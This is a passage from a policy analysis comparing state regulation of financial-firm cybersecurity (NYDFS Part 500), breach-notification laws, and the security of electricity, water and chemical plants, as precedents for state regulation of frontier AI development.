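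The regional alliances give advice and share information, and each member acts under its own law. They can do this because federal vaccine recommendations are also mostly advice. Paying for vaccines is a bigger obstacle, because federal recommendations help determine which vaccines insurers must cover and which ones the government buys for poor and uninsured children. California passed a law in September 2025 that lets its own health department set the standard for insurers the state regulates, but federal law keeps it from applying to many large employers' health plans. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, promised to keep covering the vaccines on the earlier federal list, but only through the end of 2026.

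The alliances suggest that states can coordinate without Congress and replace some federal expertise when they distrust it. But the result can be divided, because the states that joined are mostly run by Democrats, and the vaccines recommended for a child now depend partly on where the child lives.

### Responding to an outbreak and preventing one

Almost all of this history concerns diseases that already existed. Louisiana closed New Orleans because an epidemic had reached it, and Cambridge ordered vaccinations because smallpox was spreading. States have two centuries of experience with finding sick people, separating them from others and closing places where a disease spreads. Their authority to do this is beyond serious doubt, and Frazier's claim about contagions is wrong as a description of American law.

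Preventing someone from creating a dangerous pathogen requires knowing who has the materials and skills, often before anyone has broken a law, and health officers who trace infections don't usually learn this. Quarantining travelers can also give a state's residents some protection even if neighboring states do nothing, but stopping those residents from making a virus doesn't protect them from one made elsewhere.

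State AI laws are mostly preventive, since they require developers to find out whether a model could help make a biological weapon before anyone uses it that way. The police power covers both prevention and outbreak response, so the quarantine cases help answer the claim that the Constitution bars states from acting. But those cases are poor evidence that states would be good at prevention. For better evidence, defenders of the state laws have to look to regulators who inspect an industry before something goes wrong. In biology, the main examples are the few places that issue laboratory permits.

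## New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) supervises banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other financial firms licensed in New York. It examines banks and insurers before anything has gone wrong, and since 2017 it has checked their defenses against hackers. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires licensed firms to assess cybersecurity risks, plan for them and report serious incidents to the state, much as the state AI laws require of developers. Part 500 is a better test of preventive regulation by states than the laboratory permits of Boston and Cambridge, because it covers thousands of firms and NYDFS regularly fines violators.

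### What Part 500 requires

Part 500 applies to anyone who operates, or is required to operate, under a license, charter or similar authorization issued under New York's banking, insurance or financial services laws. That includes New York branches of foreign banks, licensed cryptocurrency companies and insurance brokers who work alone. NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), which rewrote much of the regulation, covers them even if other government agencies also regulate them.

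The other duties depend on a risk assessment. A firm must update it at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its cyber risk. The rules define the assessment to include risks to customers, other organizations and critical infrastructure, so New York already requires private companies to consider harm to outsiders.

Each firm must appoint a qualified chief information security officer, who may work for an affiliate or an outside contractor. The officer reports in writing to the board at least once a year, and the board must understand the subject well enough to oversee the firm's cyber risk.

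The technical rules require a firm to have testers try to break into its systems from both inside and outside at least once a year. The firm must also scan for vulnerabilities and prioritize fixing the riskiest ones. Anyone who logs in to any of its systems must use multi-factor authentication, which means two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a physical token. The firm must encrypt customer data both in storage and in transit over outside networks. The security officer may approve equivalent protections in place of multi-factor authentication or encryption in storage, but not in place of encryption in transit.

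Part 500 affects software and cloud companies indirectly, because a financial firm must assess the suppliers that can access its confidential data, set minimum security practices for them and check on them periodically. In October 2025, NYDFS reminded firms that they "may not delegate responsibility for compliance" to suppliers, according to American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk*.

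A firm must notify NYDFS within 72 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. If anyone pays a ransom, the firm must report the payment within 24 hours and explain within 30 days why it was necessary and what alternatives the firm considered. Every April the chief executive and the security officer must sign either a certification that the firm materially complied during the previous year or an admission that it didn't, with a list of the sections it failed to follow and a timetable for fixing the problems. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years.

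Small firms, such as those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, are exempt from several duties, including appointing a security officer, running penetration tests and encrypting data. They must still assess their risks, use multi-factor authentication for remote access and report incidents.

The 2023 amendments added the ransom notices, the option to admit noncompliance and a required inventory of systems. They also created a "class A" of large companies that must conduct independent audits and use tools to monitor for suspicious activity. NYDFS first proposed annual audits by outside firms, but the final rule allows internal auditors and bases the frequency of audits on the risk assessment. California and New York legislators likewise dropped outside reviews from their AI bills.

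NYDFS phased in the amendments over two years. The new notice rules took effect in December 2023, most other changes in April 2024, and the rules on governance, encryption and incident planning in November 2024. Stricter rules on scanning and user access followed in May 2025. The last phase, on November 1, 2025, extended multi-factor authentication to every system and required the inventory.

### An intrusion at a national bank group

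Suppose a holding company owns a national bank and a life insurer licensed in New York. Both send customer files through software that an outside supplier hosts. Hackers exploit a flaw in the software and copy the Social Security numbers of depositors and policyholders. The bank and the insurer each confirm the theft on a Wednesday morning.

| Entity | Does Part 500 apply? | First notice |
|---|---|---|
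| New York-licensed insurer | Yes | To NYDFS, by Saturday morning |
| National bank | No | To its federal regulator, by Thursday evening if the incident is serious enough |
| Holding company | No, unless it has its own New York license | To the Federal Reserve, on the same terms as the bank |
| Software supplier | No | To its clients, as contracts or federal rules require |

The insurer must report an incident at a supplier to NYDFS if the incident affects the insurer and the insurer is required to tell any government body about it. This theft meets that test because New York's breach-notification law requires a report to the attorney general. The insurer has to notify NYDFS even if the supplier has already done so, according to NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*. If the holding company pays the hackers to delete the insurer's data, the insurer would probably have to report the payment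 too, because the ransom rule does not specify who pays.

NYDFS would then investigate what the insurer had done before the theft. It could ask for the insurer's risk assessment, its review of the supplier, and the security terms in their contract. If the insurer had certified full compliance in April without checking the supplier, the false certification could be a separate violation.

The national bank has none of these obligations to NYDFS because it operates under a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency, and not under New York's banking law. The National Bank Act also gives the OCC nearly all power to examine national banks. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup are based in New York City, but Part 500 doesn't apply to their main banks because those have national charters. The OCC has its own security standards and requires banks to report serious computer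 incidents within 36 hours, a shorter deadline than New York's.

National banks are subject to some state laws. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a state attorney general may sue a national bank to enforce a valid state law, but may not inspect its books as a supervisor would. In 2007 the Court stopped Michigan from supervising a national bank's mortgage subsidiary, but Congress reversed that result in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. State law now applies to a national bank's subsidiaries and affiliates, including insurers, unless they have national charters themselves.

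Large financial groups often run one security program for all their companies, and Part 500 lets an insurer adopt the program of an affiliated national bank. The insurer must then make that program available to NYDFS, so state examiners may see how the bank protects shared systems. An insurer that shares systems with the bank can also fall into class A because of the bank's employees and revenue.

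Two Delta Dental companies used MOVEit, a file-transfer tool that hackers exploited in 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) warned firms about the flaw on June 2, and the companies reported their breach on December 15. On April 30, 2026, they agreed to pay $2.25 million. Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026) reports that NYDFS faulted their incident response policies.

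The hackers in the worked example pose the same danger to the bank and the insurer, but New York can regulate only the insurer. A federal banking statute prevents it from regulating the bank, regardless of the attack's scale or sophistication. A company can therefore leave New York's supervision by switching to a federal charter. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved such a switch for Paxos, a cryptocurrency company that had a New York trust charter.

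### Why federal law permits Part 500

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires financial firms to protect their customers' information. Its savings clause, in the U.S. Code's *Relation to State laws*, leaves state law in place except where that law is inconsistent with the act, "and then only to the extent of the inconsistency". *Relationship of GLBA to State Privacy, Data Breach, and Insurance Laws* (Pepper, Ross and Diamond, 2023) explains that state law that gives people greater protection does not count as inconsistent. The act therefore sets a minimum that Part 500 can exceed.

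The act also requires the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, to decide whether a state law is more protective, after consulting the relevant regulator. The revised FRONTIER Act would need a similar arrangement if Congress adopted its idea of floor preemption.

States have an even firmer basis for regulating insurers. In 1944 the Supreme Court held that selling insurance across state lines is interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate. Congress responded the next year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left insurance regulation mainly to the states, and Gramm-Leach-Bliley later made state insurance authorities responsible for enforcing its rules against insurers. Congress chose to return regulation of an interstate industry to the states, which is hard to reconcile with the White House's argument that states should not regulate AI development because it is "inherently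 interstate".

The savings clause is also a limited precedent. It prevents Gramm-Leach-Bliley from displacing state law, but it doesn't override the National Bank Act, so national banks remain outside Part 500. Congress wrote the clause and can repeal it. Part 500 is therefore strong evidence that cybersecurity is a subject of concurrent authority, but it doesn't show that Congress must leave it that way.

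### From New York to other regulators

NYDFS describes Part 500 as the first rule of its kind in the country and the model for several others. *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), an NYDFS training presentation, says these include model laws for insurers and for nonbank lenders, and a revised federal rule. Documents from the other bodies mostly support NYDFS's account of its influence, which it has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

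The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted its Insurance Data Security Model Law in October 2017, seven months after Part 500 took effect. The model law, which has no force until a state enacts it, requires insurers to assess their risks, write a security program, oversee suppliers and report incidents to the state commissioner. A drafting note states that an insurer complying with Part 500 also complies with the model law. South Carolina enacted a version in 2018, and more than twenty states have followed.

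The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) borrowed from New York as well. Its Safeguards Rule applies Gramm-Leach-Bliley to financial companies that no federal banking agency supervises, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that offer credit. The original 2002 rule required them in general terms to protect customer information. In 2019 the FTC proposed more detailed requirements, which it said it had based mainly on Part 500 and the insurance commissioners' model law. The final version, from 2021, requires a qualified person in charge of security, a written risk assessment, encryption, multi-factor authentication and regular testing. Most of the new duties took effect in June 2023.

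Two of the five commissioners dissented from the 2019 proposal. They thought detailed rules could make firms less flexible, and pointed out that New York's regulation was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. That was a sensible objection. Other regulators copied Part 500, which shows that they found it workable, but not that it had reduced breaches. The number of reported incidents can't settle the question either, because a rule that requires reporting will produce more reports.

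### Enforcement

NYDFS brought its first case under Part 500 in July 2020, against First American Title Insurance, whose website had exposed customers' documents. The company settled in November 2023 for $1 million.

Settlements have since become routine. PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025 after exposing Social Security numbers on tax forms. Healthplex, which administers dental insurance, agreed to pay $2 million that August over an attack that began with a phishing email to an employee. On August 5, 2026, the money transmitter Order Express settled for $250,000, nearly four years after ransomware encrypted just over half of its servers, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). The company had qualified for a limited exemption, but Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for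 inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) explains that it still had to conduct an adequate risk assessment.

*Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026) describes the largest recent case. In 2023, hackers phoned the help desk of the mortgage company Mr. Cooper, posed as employees and obtained temporary passwords. The breach exposed data on 14.7 million current and former customers, including hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. On November 19, 2026, NYDFS fined Mr. Cooper $4.75 million and Rocket, which had since bought it, $2 million.

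The Rocket fine involved smaller incidents, but it is more relevant to preventive regulation because it shows that a duty to report incidents is much weaker without state inspections. Intruders got into employees' email accounts six times between December 2019 and August 2021, and Rocket reported none of the break-ins. NYDFS found out only when its examiners visited in October 2021.

Other states use their licensing powers in the same way. On August 13, 2026, California's financial regulator announced an $825,000 settlement with a Utah-based mortgage company, according to Orrick's *California DFPI orders mortgage company to pay $825K for alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A 2023 ransomware attack had exposed data on more than 284,000 people, about 34,000 of them in California. States can also act together, as 51 state financial agencies did in January 2025 when they reached a $20 million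 settlement with a group of mortgage servicers led by Bayview Asset Management over a breach affecting 5.8 million customers, according to Goodwin's *51 State Financial Regulatory Agencies Enter Settlement and Consent Order* (2025).

This record supports the states' claim that they can police national companies, but the penalties are slow and often small. Five years passed between the Rocket examination and the fine. Mr. Cooper's penalty was about 32 cents per customer whose data the hackers exposed, and Rocket had paid $14.2 billion for the company. Fines of that size probably matter less to a large firm than the examinations, the repairs NYDFS can demand and the possibility of losing a license.

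### Guidance on AI-related attacks

NYDFS first addressed AI in an October 2024 letter to the firms it regulates. The letter warned about criminals using fake voices and video to trick employees, and about AI making ordinary attacks faster. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the letter also noted that AI could help defenders review security logs and detect threats.

NYDFS returned to the subject on May 21, 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos. It sent security officers a letter about frontier models that speed up finding and exploiting software flaws, along with longer guidance for periods of heightened threat. *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026), an article by lawyers in Data Protection Report, says Mythos was probably part of the reason for the guidance.

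Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) describes recommendations to fix vulnerabilities faster, check code from suppliers, have people review AI-written code before using it, and test backups. The same day, President Trump postponed signing an order that would have set up a voluntary federal clearinghouse for software flaws. But the OCC, a federal bank regulator, had also warned banks that spring about AI-assisted attacks and recommended some of the same defenses.

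The May letters created no new legal duties, but they matter because Part 500 requires firms to reassess their risks when technology changes, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that NYDFS often follows its guidance with enforcement. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that NYDFS issued further guidance in September 2026, which cites the launch of powerful AI models as a possible reason for a new risk assessment. New York could therefore respond to Mythos within weeks under a rule it adopted before such models existed.

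Suppliers are the weak point. Pape (2026), in *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech*, cites a survey in which only 58 percent of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their main technology supplier. A small bank can't easily demand better terms from a supplier with hundreds of other customers. Pape (2026), in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*, reports that the September guidance also told firms to identify where several critical functions depend on a single provider, an issue NYDFS had not raised in its earlier guidance on suppliers. Finding such a dependency is useful, but one firm can rarely remove it if the whole industry relies on the same provider.

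State bank supervisors elsewhere are also preparing to examine AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions and risk tiers in September that examiners may use. All this work concerns financial firms that use AI or could be attacked with it. NYDFS has authority over AI developers only through the office that will administer the RAISE Act.

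### Breach-notification and data-security laws

Many state cybersecurity laws, unlike Part 500, apply to companies whether or not the state licenses them. California passed the first general breach-notification law in 2002, requiring companies to tell residents when an intruder had probably obtained certain personal data about them. In the fall of 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that it had sold records to criminals posing as businesses. In February 2005 it began notifying about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to, and after a public outcry it notified roughly 110,000 people in other states. All the other states then passed similar laws, ending with Alabama in 2018.

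Congress has considered national breach-notification bills for about two decades but has not passed one that covers businesses in general. Preemption has been one of the main obstacles, since companies want a single national law and many states refuse to give up their own stricter laws.

Other state laws require companies to prevent breaches as well as report them. Since 2010, Massachusetts has required any business that holds certain personal information about its residents to have a written security program, wherever the business is located. New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires reasonable safeguards from businesses that hold New Yorkers' private data. State attorneys general enforce such laws, but the penalties are sometimes very small. In November 2026, a company that had failed to protect medical data agreed to pay New York and other states $300,000 (Ledda, 2026, *Company that failed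 to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty*). Criminals had accessed files on 4.2 million New Yorkers, so the penalty was about seven cents per New Yorker affected.

Researchers have studied the breach laws more closely than Part 500, because states adopted them at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in reported identity theft between states that had adopted a law and states that had not yet. The comparison adjusted for national trends and other differences between states. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent.

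That estimate is uncertain. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain and a breach notice may prompt more of them to do so. In that case, the true benefit could be larger than the study found.

Newer research suggests that breach notification laws have a modest effect on identity theft, which depends on how a state writes its law. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) examined breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017 and found that notification laws slightly reduced identity theft. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) compared states that adopted particular provisions with weighted combinations of states that had not. Requiring notice to consumers alone had little effect. Requiring companies to notify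 state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, while requiring notice even of low-risk breaches increased them by about 4 percent.

Kesari's result is encouraging for rules like Part 500, which depend on reports to a regulator. It also suggests that a state can ask for too many reports. But identity theft is common enough for researchers to measure small changes in its frequency, and they could not test in the same way whether incident reports prevent a rare catastrophe.

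### The complaint about duplicated rules

Financial firms complain that they have to report the same attack to too many regulators. A year after Part 500 took effect, Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS cybersecurity regulations one year later* (2018) observed that it resembled the federal rules for banks and securities firms but differed in some details and added substantial reporting duties. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told Congress in 2024 that security chiefs at the firms it surveyed were spending 30 to 50 percent of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners. The group has an interest in lighter regulation, but its complaint is plausible, because filling in several versions of the same form takes a security team's time away from responding to the attack.

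Much of this duplication is federal, however. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. Banks have 36 hours to report an incident, the securities regulator gave public companies four business days, and the FTC gives the lenders it regulates 30 days for larger breaches. Abolishing Part 500 would leave all of these federal requirements in place.

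Congress has tried to coordinate incident reporting. Once a federal agency's final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in essential industries to report major incidents to that agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, the same deadlines as New York's. A company can avoid filing twice if it already sends a substantially similar report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement, but a report to NYDFS doesn't count. In 2024 senators proposed a committee to align federal cybersecurity rules with one another, but the bill did not pass and would not have covered state rules.

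The states can answer that Part 500 already avoids some duplication. Firms may use an affiliate's security program and choose among well-known frameworks for assessing risk. When NYDFS sets a penalty, it must consider penalties from other regulators and whether the firm followed national standards. States also supervise companies that federal examiners seldom visit, an argument that is strong for insurers and money transmitters but weaker for banks. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to Pape, but every state-chartered bank with federal deposit insurance also has a federal supervisor.

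The history of the Safeguards Rule supports both sides of the preemption debate. Federal regulators could draw on New York's detailed rules because the state had acted first, and a preemptive federal law in 2016 might have prevented it from doing so. But once the FTC has adopted much the same requirements, a separate New York version adds less protection and still costs firms money.

Congress could resolve the conflict by replacing the savings clause. In 2023 the House Financial Services Committee approved a bill that would have made federal law on financial data privacy override state law, but it was never enacted. A narrower reform would let a firm file one incident report that all federal and state regulators accept. That would remove much of the paperwork during an attack while still letting New York send in examiners and set stricter rules.

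## State regulation of electricity, water and chemical plants

A state official told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that New York wrote cybersecurity rules for finance and health care before it turned to water systems. An attack on a water system, a power grid or a chemical plant could kill people on the scale that SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 address, so these industries are a closer match for catastrophic AI risk than banking is. Congress has legislated on all three and left the states a different role in each. Federal standards govern the high-voltage grid, while states enforce most federal drinking water law. The main federal program for protecting chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in 2023, but state rules remained in effect.

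### Electricity

In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and failed, and a software fault kept alarms from warning the operators. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power. Grid reliability standards were voluntary until Congress made them mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act.

Section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, covers the "bulk-power system", meaning the interconnected transmission network and the generation needed to keep it stable. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them and can order new ones. The statute expressly includes cybersecurity, and NERC's cyber standards require grid companies to control access to critical systems, train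 their staff and plan for recovery from an attack. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

The definition excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy", the lower-voltage lines and substations that bring power to homes and businesses. The Federal Power Act of 1935 had already kept federal regulators out of local distribution, so state utility commissions mainly regulate it. A commission's greatest influence comes from its control of prices. A private utility that wants customers to pay for new security equipment must ask the commission to include the cost in its rates, and the commission can refuse or demand more. Some commissions also regulate security directly. New Jersey's has required utilities to run cybersecurity programs since 2016.

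An attack in California led the federal and state governments to set security rules for different parts of the grid. In April 2013 someone fired rifles at a transmission substation near San Jose and knocked out 17 transformers. FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard for the most important transmission substations. That standard didn't cover local distribution, so California passed a law in 2014 telling its utilities commission to consider rules for it. The commission adopted rules in 2019.

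The part of the grid that states regulate carries serious risks. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by breaking into three distribution companies. In the United States, state commissions would be the main regulators of such companies.

Section 215 also has a savings clause that lets states act to protect the "safety, adequacy, and reliability" of electric service within their borders, as long as they do nothing "inconsistent with any reliability standard". A special provision lets New York set rules that make its own service more reliable than the federal standards require, provided they don't make service elsewhere less reliable than those standards do.

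The provision protected an existing system. The New York State Reliability Council, a nonprofit, had been writing rules for the state's grid since 1999. Its *Reliability Rules & Compliance Manual* (2026) is now in its 48th version, and the state's grid operator and transmission companies must follow it. Some of the rules require parts of New York City's power system to withstand the loss of two major components, one after the other.

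The separate provision for New York suggests that a stricter rule for the bulk grid in another state might count as inconsistent with the federal standard, so federal law may partly limit how strict most states' rules can be. Section 215 doesn't apply in Alaska or Hawaii, presumably because their grids don't connect to those of other states.

This arrangement gives defenders of federal control a good argument for federal AI standards. Congress put federal regulators in charge of the part of the grid where one state's failure can black out its neighbors, and a dangerous AI model could do harm in any state. But the arrangement doesn't support exclusive federal authority, because Congress left states some power even over the bulk grid.

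The statute also lets NERC or anyone affected by a state's action ask FERC whether the action is inconsistent with a federal standard, and FERC must decide within 90 days. After consulting NERC and the state, FERC may suspend the action while it decides. The revised FRONTIER Act could use the same procedure to decide which state AI laws are more protective than federal ones. The procedure would also give a federal agency a fast way to stop a harmful state rule.

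### Water

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards, and a state can take over enforcement if its own rules are at least as strict. Every state except Wyoming has done so. The act also preserves the states' authority to regulate public water systems, though a state can't excuse a system from a federal requirement. The federal standards are therefore minimums, and state inspectors do most of the enforcement.

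Federal law requires little of water systems on cybersecurity. Since 2018, systems serving more than 3,300 people have had to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and certify to EPA every five years that they have done so, but the law doesn't set minimum defenses. According to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026), cyberattacks have forced dozens of utilities to take systems offline, operate by hand or suspend billing.

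EPA tried to use state inspections to fill this gap. States regularly inspect each public water system in what the rules call a sanitary survey. Mitchell Williams' *US Environmental Protection Agency Interpretive Memorandum Addressing Cybersecurity* explains that on March 3, 2023, EPA issued a memorandum telling states that these surveys, or an equivalent state program, must also evaluate the cybersecurity of operational technology, the computers that control equipment such as pumps, valves and chemical feeds. EPA argued that its regulations already required states to inspect a system's equipment and operation, so it was only interpreting them. On that view, it didn't need to propose a new rule and take public comment.

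Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa asked the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit to set aside EPA's memorandum. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, complained that Washington was "making Iowans' water bills more costly", according to *Legal Petition for Review Filed by Three State Attorney Generals* (2023) from ASDWA, the association of state drinking water officials. Two national associations of water utilities joined the case and also questioned whether EPA had followed the proper legal process. On July 12 the court suspended the memorandum in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, The Record reported. EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, citing the litigation, according to ASDWA's *EPA Withdraws Memorandum Requiring Cybersecurity Assessments in Sanitary Surveys* (2023).

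The case is weak evidence for state authority because the court never ruled on the merits. It is also an awkward example for anyone praising state regulators, because the three states were resisting an instruction to check for cybersecurity weaknesses, at least in this form, rather than defending rules of their own.

But the case shows how much federal water policy depends on the states. The country has about 150,000 public water systems, far more than EPA could inspect alone. Under the principle the Supreme Court applied in *Murphy v. NCAA*, Congress can't order states to inspect them. It can offer states money and the chance to run the federal program, and a state that dislikes the terms can hand the program back.

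The month after EPA withdrew the memorandum, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and workers switched to manual operation. Hackers were finding such controllers on the open internet, often with the manufacturer's default password, which an inspector could easily spot. The memorandum still might not have prevented the attack, because states typically survey a system every three to five years, and many systems would have waited years for their first cybersecurity check.

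New York has since made its own rules. According to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies, they require cybersecurity training for certified operators, incident reporting, and, at larger drinking water systems, someone in charge of cybersecurity. The state consulted EPA and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to match its rules to federal guidance. Since 2017, New Jersey has required many water systems with internet-connected controls to have a cybersecurity program, although New York officials call their own standards the first in the nation.

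New York announced the final rules in March 2026, but some of the most important duties haven't started. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's New Water Systems and Public Utilities Cybersecurity Regulations*, public wastewater plants have until March 11, 2027, to adopt security controls, plan their response to an attack, and separate or secure the connections between office networks and the systems that run the plant. Plants designed to treat at least 10 million gallons a day must also monitor their networks. The first annual certifications are due on March 28, 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *New York Proposes Cybersecurity Regulations for Water Systems* reported that the drinking water rules New York proposed in 2025 applied to community systems serving more than 3,300 people, with extra provisions for those serving 50,000. It is too early to know whether the rules will reduce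 successful attacks.

Hackers attacked water systems in nine states in the summer of 2026, according to *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks* (Teale, 2026). The attacks in Michigan and Minnesota didn't interrupt drinking water, and the FBI is investigating them. *New York awards $9M to protect water systems after cyberattacks* (Heyward, 2026) reported that within days the state awarded more than $9 million to 153 local projects. That averages about $60,000 each, enough for an assessment or a modest upgrade but not for replacing an old control system. In September, Illinois legislators were working on a bill to strengthen their state's rules, according to *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* (Shea, 2026).

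### Chemical plants

Congress created a federal security program for chemical plants in 2006, out of fear that terrorists would blow up a plant or steal chemicals to make weapons. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued the first rules in April 2007, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. As the U.S. Code's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards* (2017) sets out, the program worked in stages:

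1. A facility that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical reported it to DHS.
2. DHS decided whether the facility was high-risk and, if so, placed it in one of four tiers.
3. A high-risk facility assessed its vulnerabilities and wrote a security plan.
4. DHS approved or rejected the plan. It had to reject a plan that didn't meet its performance standards, but it couldn't reject one just for lacking a particular measure, such as a certain kind of fence.

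State AI laws also let companies choose their own safety measures. A chemical plant needed DHS approval for its plan, but California has no power to approve or reject an AI developer's framework. The federal chemical program excluded water systems and certain other facilities, including some that federal nuclear and port security rules already covered.

The 2006 statute didn't mention state law. DHS proposed rules that would have let it declare state requirements preempted, and members of Congress from New Jersey, which already had its own requirements, objected. In December 2007 Congress settled the dispute in the states' favor. It allowed states and local governments to adopt security rules "more stringent" than the federal ones unless there was "an actual conflict" between the two. Congress kept this clause when it rewrote the program in 2014, and it appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic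 Security*.

This clause is some of the best evidence against the claim that only the federal government has authority over risks of mass-casualty terrorism. Congress was legislating about terrorism and chemicals that could kill thousands of people, and it still let states set stricter rules. The clause gives states more freedom than the one for the bulk grid, where only New York has clear permission to be stricter. But Congress could have chosen otherwise, and the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* lists preemption among the issues that legislators continued to debate.

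The program ended when its legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, estimates that 89 million people lived or worked near a high-risk facility in 2025. Owners and officials told GAO that the worst loss was the checking of employees against the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can't do these checks themselves because they have no access to the list. In May 2026, CISA was still exploring whether it could restart the checks under other powers. Its active staff for the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

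The watchlist is one thing that only the federal government can provide. But the states kept their authority when the federal program lapsed. The savings clause expired too, but it had only stopped federal law from displacing state rules. The states' authority to make those rules had always come from the police power.

New Jersey has regulated the risk of chemical disasters since the 1980s. It passed the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. Companies that hold more than a set amount of an "extraordinarily hazardous substance" must work out how a release could happen, write a plan to prevent one and submit to state inspections. Since 2008 they have also had to study whether safer chemicals or processes are feasible, though they don't have to adopt them. In 2005 the state separately ordered chemical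 plants to assess their vulnerability to terrorism.

The New Jersey act mainly addresses accidents, so it covers only part of what the federal program did. Congress followed in 1990 with a national accident-prevention program, which EPA runs, and again let states set stricter rules. Only a few other states, including California, Delaware and Nevada, have comparable programs. Still, for four decades New Jersey has required private companies to plan against low-probability disasters, much as the state AI laws do.

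### The 2025 preparedness order

On March 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. It declares that preparedness works best when states, local governments and individuals take charge of it, with federal support. It lists cyberattacks first among the risks to prepare for, ahead of wildfires, hurricanes and space weather. The order makes it national policy for states to play "a more active and significant role" in resilience.

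The order gave officials 90 days to publish a national resilience strategy, 180 days to recommend changes to critical infrastructure policy, and 240 days to coordinate a register of risks to national infrastructure. It gave the states no new legal powers, which they didn't need. It also gave them no money, though many of them could have used it.

Less than nine months later, Trump signed the order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, partly because of its national security implications. The two positions look inconsistent. Cyberattacks can also threaten national security, so if states should take more responsibility for resisting them, a threat to national security can't be enough by itself to bar states from regulating AI.

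The administration can reasonably reply that preparing for an attack differs from regulating the technology used in it. A state that strengthens its water plants protects its own residents without affecting people elsewhere, while one that regulates an AI developer may change a product used across the country. States already accept this division in nuclear power, where they help plan evacuations around reactors but leave reactor safety to federal regulators. The president can therefore want states to do more about cyberattacks and less about AI without contradicting himself.

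The reply is weaker as an account of state preparedness, much of which consists of regulating private companies. New Jersey prepares ambulances for a chemical leak and also requires the plant's owner to prevent one. States also need information, because they can't prepare well for an attack they don't know is possible. SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. That duty is both preparedness and regulation, so it doesn't fit the reply's distinction between the two. The reply works better against Illinois's audits, which are regulation in the ordinary sense.

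### Federal reporting rules and support for the states

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 sets 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines, but the rule needed to implement them is not yet in force. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule and did not send it to the White House for review until October 1, 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it was still under review on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Companies may report voluntarily, and some already owe reports to other regulators.

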